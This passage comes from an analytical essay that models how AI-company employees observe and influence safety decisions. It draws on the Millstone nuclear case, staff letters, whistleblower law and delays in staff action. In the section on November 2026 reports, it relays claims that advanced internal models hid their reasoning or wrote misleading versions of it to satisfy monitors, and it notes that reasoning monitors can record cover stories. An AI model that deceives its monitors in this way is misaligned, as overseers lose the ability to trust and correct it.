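An employee who leaves loses nearly all her sources of information at once. A former evaluator's knowledge of test results starts to go out of date the day she loses access, although her understanding of how executives make decisions may stay useful for a year or more. Former colleagues can update her only as far as their confidentiality agreements and their courage allow. Her departure can also reduce what the remaining staff know. Leveson notes that before American fighter pilots accidentally shot down two US Army helicopters, a person who had been key to communication between the Air Force and the Army had left. If the evaluator was the one who told product staff what the tests meant, the analyst should update the product staff's process model as well as the evaluator's.

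### Millstone: concerns that many people could see

Employees at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut could see problems and reported them, but for years this changed too little, so restricted information was not the main trouble. In *Striving for safety*, Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) analyse the case by asking how well each group could monitor the state of the system (observability) and influence it (controllability). These criteria closely match two of Leveson's four conditions.

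They describe each group as learning through nested loops. People compare what happens with what they expected, and the difference is a surprise. They also compare what happens with what they intended, and the difference is an error to correct. Around both runs a slower loop in which dealings with managers, regulators and the public change how much weight people give to new evidence. Flach and colleagues call this weight the gain. In its simplest form, the updating of a belief looks like this:

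*new belief = old belief + gain × surprise*

People overreact to noise if the gain is too high and miss real changes if it is too low. Flach and colleagues treat the gain in managers' responses to staff complaints as a matter of trust. Managers who act on every complaint waste money and effort, those who trust too little let safety erode, and no setting of the gain removes both errors.

Millstone had an excellent safety record through the 1970s and 1980s. Then construction costs, the retirement of its founding chief executive and the prospect of deregulation strained its budget. Maintenance backlogs grew, and staff complained to managers, the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which received about 50 allegations a year from employees. *Time* magazine began preparing a story about the alleged harassment of workers who raised concerns. Flach and colleagues write that the regulator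 became more involved at the start of 1996 partly because it knew about the story.

The regulator put Millstone on its watch list that January. After all three reactors shut down for refuelling and equipment problems, it ordered the owner to prove that each complied with its licence before restarting it. In October it demanded a plan for letting employees raise concerns without retaliation, and an independent third party to oversee the plan.

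Bruce Kenyon, the new head of the nuclear programme, began with a two-week assessment that included peer ratings of his managers, then fired two vice presidents and demoted a third. Some months later, management disciplined the head of the oversight department over problems that had existed for years, which many employees saw as an attack on independent oversight. After years of conflict, workers automatically assumed that anything management wanted must be bad for them. Their beliefs about management's intentions had been accurate enough at first, but were slow to change even though Kenyon seems to have been sincere. Management also made real mistakes. It fired two contractors for raising concerns, then offered them their jobs back.

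Flach and colleagues conclude that no level of the organisation could see the complete state of the system, that authority to act should match access to information, and that management rebuilt trust mainly through its actions. A staff process model should therefore list the company's treatment of earlier complaints as a source of beliefs about management. It also follows that a new chief executive does not reset those beliefs. Flach and colleagues interpreted events at one plant after the fact, and they say their framework offers no simple prescriptions. Their study can't separate the effect of the allegations from that of the press or the equipment problems. But a regulator with the power to keep reactors shut had received 50 allegations a year, and the allegations alone did not bring about the reforms.

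Their second case, slips in fast-food restaurants, shows that the people closest to the work don't always know best. Many restaurants used a floor cleaner that needs cold water, but 62% of the employees using it reported cleaning with warm or hot water. Each restaurant had too few falls for anyone there to spot the pattern, and researchers found it only by pooling data from many sites. Nuclear operators, by contrast, see their plant better than outsiders do. AI evaluators are probably like the operators when they test one model for one dangerous skill. For a fault that appears once in many thousands of conversations, they are closer to the restaurant staff, and whoever pools the logs will know more.

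### The November 2026 reports of staff doubts

In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

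Outsiders already had hints of how capable the unreleased models were. One model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and others had taken part in the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face. But outsiders could not watch the containment tests, and they could not tell from the published proofs whether a model misleads its monitors. Some employees have evidence about whether models do this, which a regulator or journalist can get only from them or from the company.

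Evaluators may also have full access to the test results and still hold a false belief about the model. Leveson and Thomas mention sensors that give correct but misleading readings, such as a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. A monitor that records a model's written reasoning could similarly produce an accurate transcript of a cover story.

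It is much less clear how widely employees share these doubts. Mills writes of "many employees" without giving a proportion or dividing her sources by company or team. Someone familiar with a debate may not be an employee, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down, and Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that the Axios report does not name the employees who fear that executives will put profit first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the public deserved to hear from the staff directly. Testimony would let people check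 who the witnesses are and what they had access to, but a handful of witnesses would not show how common their view is.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. If Coxon is right, these people's public statements understate how worried they are. This evidence comes from people who know the senior staff, and it reveals little about employees in other roles, such as sales.

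Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development. But the petition was addressed to the government, and OpenAI's chief executive said his company had helped shape its wording. Signing a petition that one's employer helped write takes less courage than refusing to work on the employer's next model, so the count is weak evidence of how many employees would strike or resign.

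Press stories also change the beliefs they describe. An evaluator who thought she was alone in her doubts now has reason to think others share them, although she can't tell whether those people work on her floor or for a competitor. In late November 2026, a careful entry for her belief about colleagues' willingness to act might read: "Some people here and at other companies doubt that the newest models can be released safely, but the share is unknown. Over 1,200 people across the industry signed a petition to the government. One researcher here resigned in September. The number who would refuse work is unknown."

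## Describing what employees can do

Employees' actuators seldom change a decision as directly as a thermostat's heating element warms a room, because other people usually have to act too. If forty engineers write a letter asking for a release to be postponed, executives still have to read it, believe it and postpone the release. For each actuator, the analyst should therefore record who receives the action, who must act next before the decision changes, and why the action might influence them. The analyst should also record what the employee could lose by taking the action and whether she can repeat or undo it.

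| Actuator | Who receives it | Who must act next | What gives it force | Cost to the employee | Repeat or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Manager, safety lead or board | The recipient, or whoever makes the decision | New facts, a written record | Usually small, occasionally the job | Repeatable with fading effect; she can withdraw it, but managers remember |
| Refusal to do a task | The manager who assigned it | The manager, who can reassign it, wait or change the plan | Shortage of people who can do the task | Discipline or dismissal | Repeatable; reversible at any time |
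| Open letter | Executives, press, legislators | Executives, or an outsider with power over them | Number and seniority of signers, publicity | Standing with this employer and later ones | Repeatable with fading effect; signers cannot unpublish it |
| Threat to resign | Executives and board | Executives or board | Cost of losing the staff, belief that they would go | Small until someone calls the bluff | Repeatable until then; easy to withdraw |
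| Resignation | Executives, and the public if announced | Nobody for the lost labour, executives for anything more | Shortage of replacements, visible sacrifice | Salary, unvested shares, access | Once; hard to undo |
| Press leak | A journalist | An editor, then someone with power over the company | Documents, public anger | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company identifies her | Repeatable while she stays anonymous; no undoing it |
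| Report to a regulator | An agency | The agency, which must investigate and then use a power | The agency's legal powers | Risk to career, partly offset by law | She can add to it, but cannot stop an investigation |

Refusals and resignations are the only entries that affect the process without anyone else having to act, because they withdraw labour. They slow the work only if the company has nobody else to do it.

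### Objecting and refusing

An internal objection often goes first to someone who lacks authority over the decision. Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures*, defines a reporting channel as internal by where it ends rather than where it starts. A company may pay an outside firm to run its hotline, but the reports come back to someone inside the company who decides what to do about them. In a diagram of the control structure, the arrow for the reports should end at that person.

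Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote the international standard for whistleblowing systems, thinks organisations generally manage their whistleblowing channels badly. Many of the managers he has met wanted to do better but did not know how. So an employee's objection can have no effect even in a company whose managers want to handle it well.

A written objection informs executives of a concern and also leaves a record, so they cannot claim that nobody told them if the release goes wrong. This gives a junior employee's memo some influence, but only over executives who expect a court, a regulator or the board to look for it one day.

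The personal consequences of objecting are hard to predict. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably can't tell which account is right, so anyone planning to object has to allow for the possibility that she was fired for objecting.

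An employee who raises an objection alerts the people it concerns, and withdrawing the objection does not undo this. Brian Martin, a former president of the support group Whistleblowers Australia, points out that people who are doing wrong can respond to a complaint by destroying evidence and preparing a cover story. In *Don't Blow the Whistle!* (Martin, 2025), he notes that advisers tell employees to collect their documents before complaining.

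Refusing a task is different because it stops some work. If one of the forty engineers refuses to prepare the model for release, her manager has to find someone else, wait, or change the plan. Refusal is the easiest of these actions to reverse, because she can resume the work the next day. It is also the easiest to overcome, since the manager may only need to give the task to a colleague or an AI agent.

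### Leaving or speaking

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for leaving and protesting, "exit" and "voice", in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation does can exit, by quitting or buying elsewhere, or use voice, which is any attempt to change the organisation, from a private conversation to a public campaign. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice is more effective when the speaker could leave, but the easier it is to leave, the less reason people have to speak up.

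Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could manage without their money because the state covered its losses, so their exit relieved its managers of pressure.

A well-funded AI company that loses a few worried evaluators may be in the same position. Suppose five members of a team of twenty would object to a reckless release, and four of them resign. The number of internal objections falls from five to one, although the model is no safer. Executives who gauge concern by counting complaints will think the problem has eased. An analyst who represents a resignation as a control action should therefore also remove that employee's feedback arrow to the executives and check whether any remaining employee provides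 the same information.

Employees who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War from within. Their colleagues came to expect the dissent, listened politely and discounted it. The same may happen to a safety lead who objects to every release, so an analyst should not assume that her tenth objection has as much effect as her first.

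Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape. Likewise, an evaluator who quits is as exposed to an unsafe model as she was before. Her choice is between speaking from inside the company, with access to the facts, and speaking from outside, with more freedom, though how much more depends on the agreements she signed.

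### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI used to make that second option very expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put it at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. A colleague who left and did sign would have kept her money, but she could no longer have raised concerns inside the company or criticized it publicly.

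OpenAI backed down in 2024 after press coverage and let former employees criticise it without risking shares they had earned, though ordinary duties of confidentiality still limited what they could reveal. An analyst looking at the company before then should treat most resignations as a loss of labour and information with no public statement.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that broad secrecy clauses in their contracts kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Whistleblower laws did not help them, because these mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal.

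Thirteen people, some of whom had already left, could not threaten to stop either company's work, so their letter's influence depended on their first-hand knowledge and the attention it attracted. Unusually, the signers wanted better means of speaking up rather than a different decision about a particular model, so they were trying to change part of the control structure itself. An analyst should draw an arrow from such a letter to the company's disclosure rules or to the legislature, not to the next model release.

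A group's second letter on the same subject usually gets less attention than its first, unless more people or more senior people sign it. A signer can remove her name later, but her employer will already have seen it.

### Coxon's resignation and the price of leaving

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned in September 2026, so the company lost little labour. His resignation was influential because of the attention it drew. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his post on X had over 115 million views.

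Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. Employees there had to stay six months to receive their first shares. Leaving before equity vests costs an employee money, which makes the resignation more convincing. Coxon could say that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, and Mills presumes that their shares had vested.

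When Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a sceptic could suspect him of helping a rival. He criticised both companies, though. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The blogger Zvi later noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

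Coxon gave up money when he resigned, which is good evidence that he is sincere but weak evidence that he is right. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, and he made some general remarks about models that know when someone is testing them. The analyst should therefore record his resignation as feedback containing a forecast and general remarks, not as a finding about a particular safeguard.

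Evan Hubinger, the senior colleague who publicly agreed with Coxon, added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Executives could ignore both men. Coxon also appealed to the researchers who were staying. In the long version of his post, which a Turkish newspaper translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (Yeniçağ), he asked them whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different terms. He had given up his own voice inside the company and was trying to get others to use theirs. If enough of them had responded with a joint demand, the analyst would have added them to the diagram as a new controller.

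Anthropic's stock market flotation, which Zvi's newsletter mentioned in November 2026, again changes how willing employees are to leave or speak out. Once they can sell their vested shares, long-serving staff depend less on their salaries and can more easily afford to quit. But they may also worry more about the share price and be less willing to say anything that would lower it. The stronger effect probably differs from person to person. For each group of staff, the analyst should ask how much equity is vested and unvested, and when they can sell.

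### Does automation weaken the threat to leave?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. If a company's models can do its research, its researchers would seem to have less leverage over it.

A rough bargaining sketch, which is not part of STPA, shows what to look for. Executives who care only about cost will give in to a threat of mass resignation when

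*p × L > C*

where *p* is the probability they attach to the staff actually leaving, *L* is what the company would lose if they did, and *C* is the cost of giving in. Suppose the company would need six months to replace the forty engineers, and each engineer's absence costs it $1 million a month. *L* is then $240 million. If executives think the chance of a walkout is one in two, the expected loss is $120 million, and they should accept a postponement that costs $100 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

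Suppose AI could take over 26% of each engineer's work. *L* falls to about $178 million and the expected loss to about $89 million, so the executives would refuse the same postponement. A modest amount of automation can therefore make a barely sufficient threat fail, but it has little effect on a threat that was much stronger than necessary.

But Anthropic's figure can't simply go into the formula, because it is an average over all the company's research, and the automated part may have little to do with the work of the people making the threat. "Leads" also doesn't mean that Claude could continue without them. If the forty engineers choose the experiments, check the results and repair the systems that the agents run on, far more work depends on each of them than before, and automation would raise *L*. Wilmers and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour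 that employees did could support either reading.

Automation will most likely affect employees' leverage unevenly. Engineers whose tasks an agent can take over lose leverage, both when they threaten to leave and when they refuse a task. The few who supervise the agents, or whose approval the company's rules require, may gain some. To tell which group certain employees are in, an analyst can ask what would stop if they were away for a month, and needs to recheck the answer often. Employees who expect their leverage to shrink have a reason to use it early.

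A standing offer from a competitor can make a researcher's threat to leave more believable, which raises *p* on the other side of the inequality. If she takes the offer, though, she may build a similar model at a company with weaker safeguards. The analyst should consider where departing employees go as well as what the first employer loses.

### Leaking

For a leak to have an effect, a journalist must decide to publish and someone with power over the company must decide to react. If Martin is right, leaking still often works better than using formal channels. He has talked with hundreds of whistleblowers and concludes that in nearly every case where a disclosure brought change, the crucial factor was publicity, in the media or throughout the organisation.

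His main example is Richard Boyle, an Australian Tax Office employee. Boyle reported debt-collection practices that were crippling small businesses, first internally and then to the tax ombudsman, without result. After he went to the media, the office stopped the practices, but it also fired him and took him to court. A judge held that the whistleblower law protected his disclosure but not his gathering of information beforehand.

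Martin acknowledges that his evidence is biased, because people whose employers dealt promptly with their reports have no need to contact Whistleblowers Australia. His experience therefore can't show how often formal channels fail, but it suggests that publicity can succeed after they fail. OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements followed this pattern.

An anonymous leaker also keeps her job and her access, unlike someone who resigns. Martin describes a worker in an Australian government body who secretly produced a newsletter, *Feral Cat*, about what was going wrong there and circulated it to colleagues. Nobody knew it was his, so he stayed and kept collecting information and producing new issues. In control terms, he could act repeatedly and still observe the process.

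Leaking anonymously would be harder at an AI company that admits only a few people to each project. A leaked test result might have only six possible sources, and the company could respond by cutting access to three people. Readers also have trouble judging how much an anonymous source could see. And a leak can't be taken back if it turns out to be mistaken or to contain details useful to a thief.

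### Reporting to a regulator: the law in December 2026

In the control structure, whistleblower law can reduce the harm an employee suffers for making a report, and it can oblige or empower someone to act on that report. The American texts do much more to protect the employee than to ensure that someone can or must act.

| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblowing Directive, applied to the AI Act |
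|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | A bill, not law | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report lawbreaking; not contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective staff, contractors, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation |
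| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's rules for frontier developers | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI; breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the public under certain conditions |
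| What reply is owed | A monthly update from large developers to users of their anonymous channel; nothing from the Attorney General | None | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, or six from an authority in justified cases |

SB 53 answers part of the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter by protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law, but it sets a high bar. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model threatens to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert help with a biological weapon.

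The forty engineers' worry about biological weapons fits this definition well, but some of the engineers may not count as "covered employees". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says that the term could include a large share of a company's staff or only its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The evaluators who run the weapons tests are almost certainly covered. An engineer who prepares the model for customers should get legal advice before relying on the law.

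According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the law applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model or have begun a training run of that size. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have stricter duties. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so employees at other developers may not have been sure that the law applied to them.

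Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to send the employee who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. The company must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone the report accuses. These requirements add two feedback arrows, one to the employee and one to the board, but they don't oblige the company to change its decision.

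A report made outside the company can reach someone with too little power to act on it. LawAI observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The recipient may also lack the expertise to assess the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that an official who hears that a model has evaded its developer's control has to understand the claim and find a way to test it. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

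Employees are protected against retaliation more by the burden of proof in court than by the fines. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with hundreds of millions in revenue.

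The federal bill would cover more people and more dangers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has no threshold of deaths or damage, includes contractors, and offers reinstatement and double back pay to employees who win their cases. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording. It protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee may have to show both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Gitau and colleagues campaign for stronger whistleblower laws. A court might read the phrase more generously, particularly because the bill requires only that the employee have a reasonable belief.

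They also list gaps in the bill. It would not protect an employee who refuses an order she believes is illegal, or one who goes to the public after other channels fail. Researchers at outside organisations that test models under a partnership would have no protection against the developer. It is unclear whether double back pay would include unvested equity, which could be most of what a senior researcher stands to lose.

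The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled the defence bill's final text by 1 December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

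A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the act would bring state safety laws for frontier models under federal control. Lau and colleagues describe a newer draft that would override only state laws less strict than the act. An analyst should date any diagram that relies on SB 53.

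In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. All member states had adopted the directive into national law by September 2024, though Vandekerckhove adds that some did so inadequately. Reporting a danger is not enough unless it involves a breach. But the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting such a risk may itself be a breach. Staff can also compare their company's conduct with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories.

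The directive has two limits that matter for an AI developer. Its deadlines for replies bind companies and national authorities, but not the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It also works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco cannot count on a European court to get her job back.

The European deadlines also affect what an employee can do next. If she has reported to an authority and it doesn't take appropriate action in time, the directive protects her if she goes public, which in effect gives her another actuator. It also protects her if she goes public when she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. A covered employee in California who sees from the monthly updates that her company is stalling can take her report to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not protect her if she takes it to a newspaper.

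## Estimating how long employee action takes

An employee who reports a breach of the AI Act to a European authority may wait three months or more for an answer. An AI company can finish and release a model in that time. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how long each staff action takes, as well as whether it would work.

Total delay is the time from the start of a hazard until staff action changes the process. It is easy to underestimate because the visible part (a letter appears, executives respond) may be only a small share of it.

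### Six parts of the delay

STPA has no standard list of delays for staff protests. The breakdown of delays below follows an action from the hazard to the controlled process.

| Part | Begins when | Ends when | What tends to lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The hazard starts | An employee recognises it | Restricted projects, unread logs |
| Deciding to act | She recognises it | She resolves to do something | Fear for her job, hope that managers will deal with it |
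| Organising others | She approaches a colleague | The group is ready to act | Bans on discussion, arguments over wording |
| Reaching the recipient | The group sends or publishes its demand | Someone with power over the decision understands it | Middle managers, the wrong addressee, garbled press reports |
| The recipient's decision | The recipient understands the demand | The recipient accepts or refuses it | Competing goals, meetings, votes |
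| Execution | The recipient accepts | The process changes | Contracts, technical work, the start date of a law |

Some actions skip parts. An engineer who refuses a task alone doesn't have to organise anyone or wait for a recipient. A press leak adds a part, the time a journalist needs to check the story.

Suppose, using invented figures, that executives schedule a release in 35 days, before the biological weapons tests will be finished. The forty engineers take 10 days to notice the conflict, 7 to decide to act, 14 to agree on a letter and 1 to deliver it. Executives then take 14 days to decide and 2 to change the plan. The total is 48 days, so the plan changes 13 days after the release. If one evaluator had as much influence alone as the group, the 14 days spent agreeing on a letter would be unnecessary, and executives would postpone the release one day before it was due.

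In practice, estimates should be ranges, because an executive who usually answers within two weeks may occasionally take three months. The analyst should compare the deadline with both the likely estimate and the long one. Some parts of the process also overlap, since colleagues can still be deciding whether to sign after the first names are public. The best evidence is the company's own history of when each earlier petition or hotline report began and when anything changed.

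### Time lags in control theory, and two remedies

Leveson treats time lags as normal in every control loop. Measurements take time to arrive, and a command takes time to change the process. For example, a pilot needs a moment to react to a collision warning, and the aircraft needs longer to change course. Leveson adds that analysts may have to infer lags they cannot observe. The time executives spend privately discussing a letter before answering it is probably one such lag.

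If the process responds slowly, the controller has to predict when an action will be needed and take it beforehand. For staff, this means objecting when executives set the release date, before the disputed tests are due. If feedback is slow, the controller has to predict when its previous action will have taken effect. A group that has won a promise of more tests needs to know when those tests should start, or it may renew its protest too early or give up too soon.

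One of Leveson's remedies is to delegate responsibility to a lower level that gets its information sooner. Letting evaluators at an AI company halt a release themselves would eliminate most of the time employees spend organising, reaching executives and waiting for their decision. Giving evaluators faster access to test results without that power would shorten only the time they take to notice a problem.

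Her other remedy is to set controls in advance, so that safety doesn't depend on feedback arriving in time. Her example is the two Army helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994. The helicopters' older radios could not receive transmissions from the fighters' new jam-resistant ones, so the crews could not talk to each other however quickly they reacted. An order to use an older radio near the helicopters would have solved the problem, and the fighter pilots already had such orders for other types of friendly aircraft.

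Leveson calls the mismatch between the radios "asynchronous evolution": one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in the others. An AI company has the same problem if its models change every few months while its complaints procedure is still designed for one big release a year.

A waiting period is a control set in advance. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself beyond human control, but it also gives staff time to object.

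Slow decisions can weaken a safety body. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) studied a plan to give NASA an independent technical authority. They listed slow decisions as one of four general risks, because delay would reduce both the decisions' effect and support for the authority. A staff campaign has no official standing, so it probably loses supporters faster.

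### Project Maven and the letter to OpenAI's board

The table gives dates for two famous letters and a recent one. The dates for the first two come from press reports of the time, which gave different signature counts because people kept signing.

| | Project Maven | OpenAI staff letter | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Google's work for the Pentagon on software to analyse drone footage | The board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive | Tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary |
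| Start of the clock | Contract in September 2017, public on 6 March 2018 | 17 November 2023 | No single date |
| Letter public | 4 April 2018 | 20 November 2023 | 28 July 2026 |
| Signatures | Over 3,100 at publication, later about 4,000 | Over 500 at first, over 700 of about 770 staff within a day | 1,134 on the first day, 1,224 by the next |
| Addressee | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | The US government |
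| Decision | 1 June 2018: Google will not renew the contract | 21 November 2023: Altman will return under a mostly new board | No programme of the kind requested by early December 2026 |
| Execution | Contract due to end in March 2019 | Altman formally back on 29 November 2023 | None by the government; some companies took steps of their own |
| From letter to decision | 58 days | Under two days | Over four months so far |

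There is fairly good evidence that protest changed Google's decision. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, reportedly told employees that Google would not choose the project again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Critics in the press and universities contributed to that backlash, but it began with staff, about a dozen of whom resigned.

The 58 days understate the total delay. Google had signed the contract about six months before most of its staff heard of the project, and work continued for another nine months after it decided not to renew. The decision came about eight months after the signing, and the contract ended about eighteen months after it. Most of that time passed before staff knew of the project or after Google had made its decision, so a history of the letter alone would leave it out.

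OpenAI's staff acted faster because almost every part of the delay was close to zero. The board announced the dismissal publicly, so nobody had to discover it. Nearly all the employees had the same complaint, and Microsoft had offered them jobs if they left. The recipient was a board of four people, and a single announcement was enough to carry out most of what the signers wanted. An evaluator who finds a subtle fault in a restricted project has none of these advantages. The staff also had powerful allies: Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back, and talks about his return had started before the letter appeared. (Whether his return made OpenAI safer is a separate question.)

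### What followed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day it appeared.

News coverage would have given many readers a different impression. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) has the stronger demand in its headline, and CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) described the letter as a call for tighter regulation. An official who relied on either report would have responded to a demand the signers had not made. The time a message takes to reach its recipient should therefore include any time needed to correct such misunderstandings.

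Many employees signed the 2026 letter, but they were a small share of the workforce. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a rough count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff totals: 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. By comparison, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter. The 2026 signers also made no threats, so the US government could ignore them without losing anyone's labour.

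**The government did not do what the letter asked.** On 23 September a senior Pentagon official rejected a slowdown as unilateral disarmament, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A few days later the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was expected to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This was the closest the government came to meeting the request, since pacing the whole industry would need some agreement with China, but a dialogue is still a long way from working tools.

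President Trump showed little interest in them. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) quotes him on 29 September asking why he would want to do anything with China when America was leading. In November he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But no written statement included the agreement, and Trump again rejected any regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

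AI legislation in Congress had "largely stalled" by 30 November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though Democrats would control both houses from January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The recipient's decision could therefore take years and may be a refusal.

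An analyst should also check who in government now receives what staff send. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been told to report informally to a White House office as well. A warning might reach the president's advisers sooner this way, but it would also reach people who have already decided against new limits.

The companies went further than the government, although the letter was not addressed to them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it at once. On 12 September, 46 days later, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. At the end of September OpenAI delayed a model. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical staff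 had moved to work such as alignment, security and monitoring, and that over 100 more would follow. By early December OpenAI had also accepted some form of embedded outside evaluators and proposed tracking progress by how well its base models predict text (Zvi).

### "Followed the letter" and "was caused by it"

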